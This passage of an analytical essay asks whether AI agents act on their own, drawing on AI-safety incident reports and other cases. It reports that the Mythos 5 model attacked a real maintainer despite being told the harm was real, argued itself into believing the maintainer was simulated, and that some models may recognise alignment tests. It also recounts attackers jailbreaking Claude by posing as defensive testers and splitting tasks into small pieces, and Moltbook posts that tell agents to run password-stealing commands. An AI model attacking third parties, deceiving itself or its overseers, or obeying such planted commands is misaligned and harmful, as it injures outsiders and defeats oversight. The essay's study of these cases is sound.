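2. They added statements to the summary, as if the model had learned these things earlier. Each one suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program made up realistic results for its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
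4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm someone, but it attacked anyway. With sixteen, it still attacked in every replay. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true attack rate in that condition could be from about 3% to 31%.

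The sixteen changes together had no visible effect, so there is little need to separate the effect of each one. Mythos 5's mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore probably wasn't what kept the attack going. Information about who would get hurt made no difference, although a direct prohibition made a large one.

The replays began when Mythos 5 had already planned the attack and was about to carry it out, and the summary still described that plan. Learning the truth at that stage did not stop the model, but it might have chosen a different plan if it had known from the start that the maintainer was real. It may also have suspected that the results were made up. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often.

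### Stated reasons and actual causes

The replays also make it harder to take a model's reasoning at face value, even in an unaltered log. Someone who read only the original transcript could easily have concluded that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was closer to motivated reasoning, where someone starts from the conclusion they want and finds arguments for it.

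Their evidence is that the model's invalid arguments all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument like this one and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used the most, and every invalid argument they found from any other model also supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

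This is fairly good evidence of bias. But the researchers drew up the list themselves, knowing that the maintainer was real, so they may have been quicker to notice bad arguments for the wrong answer. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on what the models wrote and said, and that it is unclear how to verify this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's summary. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Adding the GPT-5.6 Sol run gives ten, which matches AISI's figure. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe and dishonest.

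The two teams investigated separately but shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement on how to interpret the behaviour is not fully independent. Their agreement on whether a person ordered the attack is stronger evidence. AISI wrote the instructions and Anthropic built the model, so each had some reason to blame the other, and researchers from both could read the unredacted transcripts. If AISI had told the agent to deceive the maintainer, Anthropic would have had good reason to point this out. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

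AISI then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six ranged from 0% to 8%. Shambaugh had no figures of this kind when he estimated how likely it was that an agent had attacked him unasked. These rates show that the answer can depend heavily on the model. They can't be applied directly to his case, because an agent in a hacking test with its safeguards off is in a very different position from one fixing bugs in scientific software.

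The low rates are also hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising this kind of test.

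## Can outsiders check a laboratory's claim that its AI worked alone?

Outsiders got to read transcripts from OpenAI and AISI because something had gone wrong. A company that announces a success is under less pressure to open its records. Outsiders can usually examine the result, but they depend on the company's description to know how much people helped.

Users of M, an assistant that Facebook began testing in its Messenger app in 2015, were not told when a person was answering them. M's software tried to work out what a user wanted, and when it failed, a person took over the conversation. Facebook had said that people supervised M, but the extent of their involvement was secret. After Facebook announced M's closure in January 2018, it came out that people had answered at least 70% of the requests.

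Language models can now plainly do the kind of work behind the results that laboratories announced in 2026, so it is much less plausible that hidden staff did most of it. The doubts are about smaller human contributions, such as a hint in a prompt or a choice about which lead to follow. These take a person little time but can determine what an AI finds.

### The enzyme search

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously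 discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the team gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. After 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to review.

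According to Anthropic's own account of the run, the agents found the enzyme system through a detour. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. If that account is accurate, it is evidence against heavy human steering, because someone who wanted the agents to find this system would be unlikely to rely on a detour.

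Before the search began, people had also narrowed it a great deal by naming an enzyme in the brief, which took only a few words. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of that enzyme, or roughly one in every 9,500 clusters in the database.

If a laboratory says only that people wrote a prompt and then stepped back, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt gave a topic or a detailed method. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes another project with minimal human involvement after an initial prompt, which it links to. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the prompt was roughly 16,000 words long.

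Anthropic's own documents also differ on what people did afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares them. The announcement says the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work." According to the technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." So people directed some of the computer analysis too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closer to the technical report when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude." Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, likewise wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

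### The Copenhagen objection

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", since first finding them in unusually large phages in 2022. The team had not published the work, but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, made the overlap widely known.

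Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's conversations. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish summary of the Times article, says his main question was whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from the Copenhagen work. But Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

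These two suspicions are easy to confuse. If Claude had learned about the enzymes from the Copenhagen team's conversations, the discovery wouldn't have been independent, but the search could still have been autonomous, with nobody at Anthropic telling the agents what to look for. If a scientist at Anthropic had pointed the agents towards these enzymes, the agents would deserve less credit for the discovery, even if it owed nothing to Copenhagen.

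Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. If true, this rules out the first suspicion but has little bearing on the second, since a biologist could know about these enzymes without reading anyone's conversations. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

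Shipman's remark supports both sides. If many biologists knew about the systems, one of those biologists could have shaped the brief or recognised the right report among the 19. But it also means the pattern wasn't especially hard to find, so 949 agent sessions devoted to this one family of enzymes could well have come across it without a leak or a hint.

Outsiders can check parts of the result. They can examine the DNA that contains the repeats, and Anthropic drew some of its evidence from published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*. They would need the full brief, the agents' transcripts and a record of how people handled the 19 reports to check how the search went. Mestre's side of the dispute is also hard to check fully, because his team's work is unpublished too. Dated notes or old conversations with Claude could show what the team knew and when.

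Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a popular post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic has not yet done that. This complaint about the finding's importance is reasonable, but it would apply equally if a graduate student had spotted the repeats, so it isn't evidence that people steered the agents.

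### A proof without a history

In October 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim of autonomy, about an algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computer scientists had relied for 27 years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

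According to a short provenance statement accompanying the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input." Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement doesn't specify who gave the model the problem, so "no human input" presumably means no human help after the model received it.

The mathematics is unusually open to checking. Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets anyone check every step by running software. OpenAI announced its own refutation on the same day, and Szeider examined it in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* using only published files. He confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the main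 theorem tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

None of this helps determine whether a human contributed, because a proof doesn't show how it was found. For example, Anthropic's paper cites work on tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers). If a researcher had told the model to try tensors, the finished proof and its references could be the same as if the model had thought of using them itself, and Lean would accept the proof either way.

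Some indirect evidence supports Anthropic's claim. Nobody is known to have had this algorithm before October 2026, and a mathematician who had it would have had strong reasons to publish it. A person is therefore unlikely to have supplied the solution, whereas in the enzyme case several people already knew about the system. Someone could still have given the AI a hint about where to look, which is much easier to come up with than a proof.

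Public criticism has been about other matters. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that AI models wrote the Lean proof, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. That concerns whether the two versions match, but even if they match perfectly, the provenance statement is still the only evidence about human input.

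Anthropic has disclosed more about an earlier result, a new lower bound that Claude found while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner then told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 other agents and found the new bound.

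For the rest of the time, Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress. Sumner supplied no mathematics, but he decided to continue after 650 failures. A company could easily leave out this kind of help when it describes a result as the AI's own work, and outsiders couldn't detect the help from the mathematics.

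### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about hackers who had used Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and had split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per target.

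Some security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why attackers should get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else does. Anthropic itself had acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its work.

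Anthropic said that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders could check that the attacks took place. The day after publishing its announcement, it corrected a large error in a figure it had offered as evidence of how automated the attack was. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

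The traces that Beaumont wanted would have helped other companies check whether the same hackers had attacked them. They would not have confirmed the 80–90% figure, because a victim's records, like Hugging Face's log, show what an attacker did, not whether a person or a model chose to do it. Even Anthropic could see only what the hackers did through Claude. If they also spent days choosing targets, building their software or studying stolen files by hand, Anthropic would have had to guess how much that work added to the total.

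### Counting steps and counting decisions

Anthropic's two figures measure different things. The 80–90% is a share of the work, while the four to six decision points are a count of the times when people chose what would happen next. Suppose that an attack on one organisation takes 1,000 steps, of which AI carries out 850. By steps, the attack is 85% autonomous. Now suppose that seven decisions shape the attack, divided in a way that fits Anthropic's description:

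| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which organisation to attack | People |
| How to explore its network | AI |
| Whether to go from exploring to breaking in | People |
| Which weakness to use | AI |
| Whether to use the stolen passwords | People |
| Which of the stolen data is valuable | AI |
| How much data to take away | People |

AI makes three of the seven decisions, so by this measure the same attack is 43% autonomous.

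Both numbers are easy to change. If the software splits each of the AI's steps into ten smaller ones, the AI carries out 8,500 of 8,650 steps and its share rises to 98%, although the people involved do the same work as before. The share of decisions also depends on which decisions someone chooses to count. If we add 93 minor choices by the AI, such as which command to run next, it makes 96 decisions out of 100.

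The share of steps that AI performs helps estimate how much labour an attacker saves. If AI does 80–90% of the steps and each would take a person equally long, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. But the share is very little help in judging who is in charge. Claude's agents ran 2,400 commands during the work on the Riemann hypothesis. If Sumner had sent 24 messages, they would have made up about 1% of the combined total, yet one message from Sumner restarted the whole effort.

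To show who directed an action, it is better to say who made which decisions than to give a percentage. In the espionage campaign, people picked the targets and approved the break-ins and the theft, so these actions were human-directed even though AI carried out most of the steps. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI also carried out nearly all the steps, but the agents had picked the target themselves.

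## Is an agent that plays a human-written role acting on its own?

Listing who made each decision works well when people made some decisions and software made others, as in the attack on Hugging Face. It works less well on Moltbook, where agents often made decisions while playing a character that a person had written. Captain Clawd, one of the agents Alexander describes, talked like a pirate, presumably because its owner told it to. But the owner may never have read any of its posts.

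### The puppet argument

In a passage that Schneier on Security reprints, MIT Technology Review argued that people direct even the posts that bots write, calling this "more puppetry than autonomy". It said that people create and verify the accounts and supply the prompts, and that the agents "do not do anything that they haven't been prompted to do."

An OpenClaw agent can wake on a timer and write a post that nobody asked for, so this argument is wrong if taken literally. A stronger version avoids that problem. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so whatever makes one agent different from another is in its text files and settings. Somebody wrote those files or accepted the defaults, somebody set the timer, and somebody at Moltbook wrote the suggestions that agents read on each visit. Without these, Captain Clawd would just be a model that many other people are using at the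 same time. Everything that makes it Captain Clawd came from people, so it makes little sense to ask whether it acted on its own. The argument also keeps attention on those people, when talk of "rogue" agents can excuse them.

However, configuring an agent gives a person much less control than working a puppet does. A puppeteer chooses each of the puppet's movements, knows about it beforehand and can stop it. Someone who writes a persona file chooses a character and can probably foresee its tone, but can't stop a post before it goes up unless they read the drafts. Similarly, an employer who hires a salesman, writes the sales manual and sets the working hours doesn't choose every sentence the salesman speaks.

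Agents also react to one another. 10a Labs agrees with the puppet argument that owners determine an agent's core behaviour, but adds that their instructions can spread and combine into "outcomes that no single human directly controls." If one agent replies to a second that was replying to a third, three owners have each supplied part of the conversation, and perhaps none of them wanted the result.

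The answer depends largely on how specific the owners' prompts were. Alexander searched X and found only four people or agents willing to discuss their prompts, most of whom described a variant of "be crazy" or "go viral". Four is a tiny sample, and an owner who had dictated a famous post would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, a person who tells an agent to go viral has chosen an aim and left the model to choose how to pursue it, such as by founding a religion or complaining about its job.

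### How much does a persona file decide?

If the puppet argument is right, the text that people wrote should account for most of what agents do. The researchers behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, from Columbia University, could test this because they wrote the files themselves. They ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. One had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, and four had a different language model. The rest had different operating rules. These are the results for the first nine:

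| Agent | What the researchers changed | Average words per post or comment | Communities it posted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | 92 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9 | 5 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84 | 4 |
| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122 | 7 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 5 |

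The personality file made the biggest difference. Explainer wrote 28 times as many words per message as Oracle, and Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. But the researchers had picked personalities that were as different as possible and had told Oracle to speak rarely, so the large spread is unsurprising.

The choice of model mattered too. Opus wrote more than twice as much per message as GPT 5.4 from the same files, and two of the models never left the site's general forum. Nobody had written those differences into a file. The researchers ran only one agent of each kind, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

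These results support the puppet argument more for how an agent behaves than for what it says. Whoever wrote Contrarian's file could be confident that the agent would object to things, but the file didn't determine which posts the agent would find or what it would say about them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for the same division across the whole site. When Moltbook changed its instructions, the amount of posting, commenting and spam also changed, but the flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and interchangeable identities stayed the same. They attribute these stable traits to the underlying models. They also found that hard limits changed behaviour overnight but agents largely ignored softer guidance, which counts against the view that agents only carry out what people write.

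People also trained the models, as a defender of the puppet argument could point out. But by that standard, people direct everything any software does, and the term "human-directed" no longer distinguishes one post from another.

### "Profound individual inertia"

Another argument for puppetry is that agents don't seem to learn from each other. De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, relays Jing Wang's finding that Moltbook's agents show "profound individual inertia", meaning that their initial prompts and underlying models drive what they do, and contact with other agents hardly changes it. Wang also noted that 93% of posts get no response, the agents have no shared memory, and there are 88 agents for every human owner. De Mooy summarizes Moltbook as largely humans acting through AI proxies.

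The last figure counts registered accounts, most of which never posted. The lack of responses isn't evidence that humans dictated the posts either, because other agents can ignore an autonomous post as easily as a dictated one. The claim about inertia is more relevant.

The same phrase appears, with detailed measurements, in Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (neither Li is the one who studied posting times). They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar lists. For every agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier half and the later half and measured how far apart the averages were:

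drift = 1 − cosine similarity (early average, late average)

A drift of zero means that the averages point in the same direction, as they would if the agent's subjects had stayed the same overall. Most agents drifted modestly, and in no common direction. The researchers then checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved towards whichever of its last ten had earned the most votes. The posts moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post also didn't bring an agent's own later posts closer to it.

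Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's path appears to be "an intrinsic property of their underlying model or initial prompt". Only the prompt would be the owner's doing, and they couldn't separate the two because they studied public posts, not the owners' prompts. Their tests also concern whether agents influence each other, not whether people direct them. A person who ignored votes and wrote about the same few subjects for two weeks would show the same inertia, and we wouldn't conclude that someone else was directing them.

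Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and compared each agent's posts with its declared persona, the description it gives of itself. They also paired posts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, and counted as a match any similarity higher than 95% of these random pairs. By this standard, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments matched the agent's own description, so posts matched it barely more often than they matched a randomly chosen agent's. The average similarity also fell over an agent's first week, from 0.509 to 0.476.

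This evidence that human-written roles don't control agents is weaker than it looks. A public description isn't the same as a SOUL.md file, and a persona such as "sarcastic assistant" affects an agent's tone more than its subjects. Also, 57% of the posts in the dataset were fixed-format commands for mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on Moltbook. These would match almost no persona, but the owners very likely wanted them sent. If the comparison included them, it counted some of the most human-directed activity on the site as a departure from the human's script.

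Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, which they interpret as a response to reward. This finding is compatible with the vote test by Li and colleagues, who looked at what agents wrote about and not how often they posted. But the owner could be the one responding, since someone whose agent has just gone viral has an obvious reason to run it more.

### Real causes and real effects

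Alexander proposes asking whether a post has real causes and real effects, rather than whether the agent means what it says. He leaves the question of consciousness to philosophers.

An agent might write that it hates its life because its human is making it work on a cryptocurrency site. The post has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and is more likely to complain when the project has more bugs. The owner could partly test the "hate" by later telling the agent to make money, offering it a choice between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop, and seeing whether it picks the shop. Alexander thinks "annoyed" is a natural word for an internal state that makes the agent complain and then avoid similar work, whether or not the agent feels anything.

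He imagines an agent religion that forbids tool calls on the Sabbath. It would have real effects if programmers found that their agents stopped working one day a week.

His main illustration is a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps asking himself what a real barbarian would do, and follows the answer so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor, by which point it hardly matters whether he is pretending.

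Both tests apply to a post that Astral Codex Ten lists as the second most upvoted on Moltbook at the time. In it, an agent complained in Chinese about context compression, the same process that apparently made Summer Yue's agent forget her instruction. The agent called its forgetfulness "embarrassing" and admitted registering a duplicate account.

The post has a real cause if the agent did lose its notes. Moltbook's records could show whether the duplicate account exists, and the operator's log could show whether the software had compressed the conversation before the agent created it. A researcher with logs from many agents could also check whether complaints like this usually follow compression. If agents that have never lost anything complain just as often, they are probably imitating a popular kind of post. 10a Labs found that memory was the largest topic among heavily discussed posts,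 so agents had many examples to imitate.

The post has a real effect if the agent behaves differently afterwards, for example by saving its account name to a file. The effect would be bigger if an agent built a memory tool that other people's agents then used.

None of this would reveal whether a person had asked for the post. An owner could have typed "tell Moltbook about your most embarrassing mistake", and the complaint could still pass both tests. A post can also fail the first test without any human involvement. Alexander found an agent claiming that it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, although agents like it had existed for only a few weeks. He concluded that it was making this up, which models can do without help. His tests help readers decide how seriously to take a post, but they don't show who directed it. Alexander still cares about that, and if an owner's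 prompt was "Start a religion", he regards the resulting religion as "just order execution".

After Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". Agents kept founding things and abandoning them, he thought, because even the best model could manage only tasks that take a person about four hours. He wrote that the barbarian would be real if he could gather a horde, but he can't. For the same reason, Alexander came to doubt the owner who said that Crustafarianism had happened "while I slept". He thought a religion that kept going for three days probably had a person behind it, or a prompt telling the agent to keep working on it.

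Alexander expected this to be temporary, and it was. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) reports that by July roughly 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A project lasting several days is therefore no longer a good sign that a person is keeping it going.

### If everything a model writes is role-play

Alexander also discusses a theory from the pseudonymous writer Janus that all AI behaviour is a kind of pretence. On this view, when ChatGPT answers a question about pasta, it is playing a helpful assistant, and it plays the part so well that the user gets a working recipe. Similarly, if an agent pretends to write a program well enough that the program runs, it has actually written the program.

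If this simulator view is right, "it was only playing a role" can't show that a person directed an action, because it is true of every action a model takes. It isn't reassuring either, since a model playing a villain can delete the same files as a real villain with the same access. How much of the role a person supplied matters more. If an owner writes only "you are a rabbi" instead of dictating a speech, the model produces nearly everything it says from what it learned in training.

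The view doesn't settle whether a model would drop a role once the consequences became real. Alexander thought the agents might step back from an evil plot that was starting to work and call it "a fun roleplay". Or telling a model it is a lobster might take it too far from the situations its safety training covered. The UK AI Security Institute's replays are some evidence for the more worrying possibility, since Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers added clear statements that the maintainer was real. But Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test and had no assigned character, so an agent playing a lobster on Moltbook might behave differently.

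The main weakness of the simulator view is that it can explain almost any result. On this view, an agent that follows its persona file is playing that character, and one that ignores the file and sounds like every other agent is playing the default assistant. The view becomes testable only when someone specifies in advance which role the model will play.

### What an observer could check

Each position does imply something that an observer with the right access could look for:

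| Position | Prediction | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are puppets | The files and prompts largely determine what an agent does | Run the same files many times and see how often the agent does the same thing |
| A post has real causes | Complaints follow actual problems, and stated dislikes affect later choices | Compare posts with logs, then offer the agent a choice of work |
| A post has real effects | Agents behave differently outside Moltbook afterwards | Compare their ordinary work before and after |
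| All output is role-play | A new role changes the agent's apparent goals as well as its tone | Give the same model the same task with different roles |

The first check would help with a case like MJ Rathbun's, because the agent's operator published its SOUL.md file. If someone ran an agent with that file through a hundred staged rejections and it responded with an attack in ninety of them, the configuration would have largely determined the outcome, and the operator could have foreseen it by testing. Two attacks in a hundred would suggest that the file allowed an attack without making one likely. Neither result would show what the operator typed on the day of the actual incident.

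Other disagreements are only about words. Suppose an owner writes "you are a revolutionary" in a persona file, a timer wakes the agent, and the model writes a manifesto that nobody reads before it is posted. Cobus Greyling, who holds that nothing on Moltbook happens without explicit human direction, could call this human-directed because the owner wrote the part. Someone who asks whether anyone requested that particular post would call it autonomous. Reading the complete log wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on everything in it. They would have a factual dispute only if one of them thought the owner knew, or could have predicted, what the agent would write.

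## Why make rules before the question is answered?

Several people who have studied these cases think lawmakers needn't wait to learn who directed an agent, because the harm calls for much the same response whether or not a person asked for it.

### Three versions of the argument

Scott Shambaugh, the target of MJ Rathbun's attack, writes on The Shamblog that either someone set the agent up to hit back at people or it came to do so without being told, and that "neither is good news". If a person ordered the attack, anyone can have software dig up information about a stranger and publish a smear, with little risk of getting caught. If nobody ordered it, people are running software that may attack whoever gets in its way.

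He later added that both threats can exist at once. If an agent can drift into attacking people by rewriting its own personality file, someone could easily make it do so on purpose. He is right, but the reverse doesn't follow, because an agent that attacks on command might never do so unasked. Easy, deliberate harassment is therefore a threat under both explanations, and only the threat of unprompted attacks is in doubt.

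Shambaugh also worries about scale. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he thinks someone who could once go after a few people could now target thousands by running a hundred agents. He estimates that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side. He also believes ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to write the attack, but that is less certain because OpenClaw agents often run on the same companies' models.

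Shambaugh's proposals follow from how people normally deal with dishonesty. An Ars Technica article about the attack contained quotations from him that AI had made up. The reporter apologised, the publication issued a statement, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. Nobody could hold MJ Rathbun to account in this way. Shambaugh therefore wants rules for identifying agents, tracing them to their owners and holding operators liable, and he wants platforms to enforce those rules. He adds that AI companies' safeguards can't replace such rules, because they don't cover the freely available models that people run on their own computers.

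Michelle De Mooy, an independent policy researcher, makes a similar argument about Moltbook. She accepts that the site is largely people acting through agents, but argues that it produces "measurable harms" anyway. She points to the 1.5 million exposed keys and to malicious agents that recruit others into cryptocurrency scams through ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. She also cites a Stanford study in which models that competed for engagement produced much more disinformation, even when told to be truthful.

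These examples vary in strength. The exposed keys came from an ordinary database mistake, which would need fixing even on a site used only by people. The Stanford result may well apply to Moltbook, but De Mooy does not measure the effect there.

Her examples support acting now, but her remedies also go beyond them by partly assuming that the models are the source of the trouble. She wants developers to disclose which models' outputs they trained on and to document their models' recurring habits, and she wants regulators to watch for models becoming too alike. These measures could help with bad habits that spread from model to model, but they would do little about a person who uses an agent to run a scam.

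Security researchers at 10a Labs make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In their report, reprinted in the essay *No Agent's Land*, they acknowledge the dispute over who was really posting on Moltbook and write that their findings "do not depend on resolving this question."

One study found 3,378 posts, about 1.5% of its sample, with explicitly malicious content, such as attempts to collect passwords or get agents to run harmful commands. Suppose a post tells agents to run a command that sends their owners' passwords to a stranger. The damage depends on what the command does and whether an agent runs it, not on whether a person or a model wrote the post. The defence is also the same, because an agent that never runs commands from strangers is safe from this attack in either case.

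### When an answer is worth nothing

Decision theory gives a way to check this reasoning. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone answers a question before deciding. Let *p* be the probability that a person directed a harmful action, and let L(*a*, directed) and L(*a*, autonomous) be the losses from choosing option *a* in each case. "Min" means the loss from whichever option does best:

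Loss without the answer = min over *a* of [*p* × L(*a*, directed) + (1 − *p*) × L(*a*, autonomous)]

Loss with the answer = *p* × min over *a* of L(*a*, directed) + (1 − *p*) × min over *a* of L(*a*, autonomous)

Value of information = loss without the answer − loss with the answer

Without the answer, one option has to serve for both cases. With it, a lawmaker can choose the best option for each. Now suppose that the choice is between imposing duties on operators and waiting, with these made-up losses, which include both the harm that remains and the cost of any rules:

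| Option | Loss if directed | Loss if autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Operator duties | 3 | 4 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 |

The expected loss from operator duties is 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − *p*. This is never more than 4, while the loss from waiting is always 10, so operator duties are the better choice whatever the value of *p*.

For example, Shambaugh puts the probability that nobody directed the attack at 75%, so *p* is 0.25 and operator duties have an expected loss of 3.75. For someone who is 90% sure that a person directed it, the expected loss is 3.1. Both should choose operator duties, even though they disagree strongly about what happened.

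Learning the answer wouldn't change this. A lawmaker would choose operator duties either way, losing 3 if a person had directed the attack and 4 if nobody had. The expected loss with the answer is again 4 − *p*, so the value of information is zero. Even a free and flawless investigation would not improve the decision, and delaying the rules until it finished would allow more harm.

This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The value of information is zero whenever the same option is best under both explanations. It can be positive when the best option differs, as it does for some decisions about agents.

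However, the result shows only that the dispute over autonomy is no reason to delay, not that operator duties are a good idea. If the duties cost 12 under one explanation and 13 under the other, waiting would be best under both, and the value of information would still be zero. The case for acting depends on the claim that waiting costs more than the rules would, and Shambaugh, De Mooy and 10a Labs don't estimate what their preferred rules would cost.

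Other questions may therefore be worth answering first. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, so operator duties have an expected loss of 3.5, and that waiting is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or 2. Without more information, operator duties are still better, since waiting has an expected loss of 6. But a lawmaker who first learned the loss from waiting could wait if it was 2 and impose duties if it was 10. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.75, to 2.75. A study of how often agents harm people could be useful even if it didn't show who had directed them.

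### California: no blaming the machine

Some laws already treat an agent's autonomy as irrelevant to at least part of a case. A recent example is California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes the bill's aim as accountability when AI causes harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the bill's prohibition "narrow but targeted".

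The bill added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from using the defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

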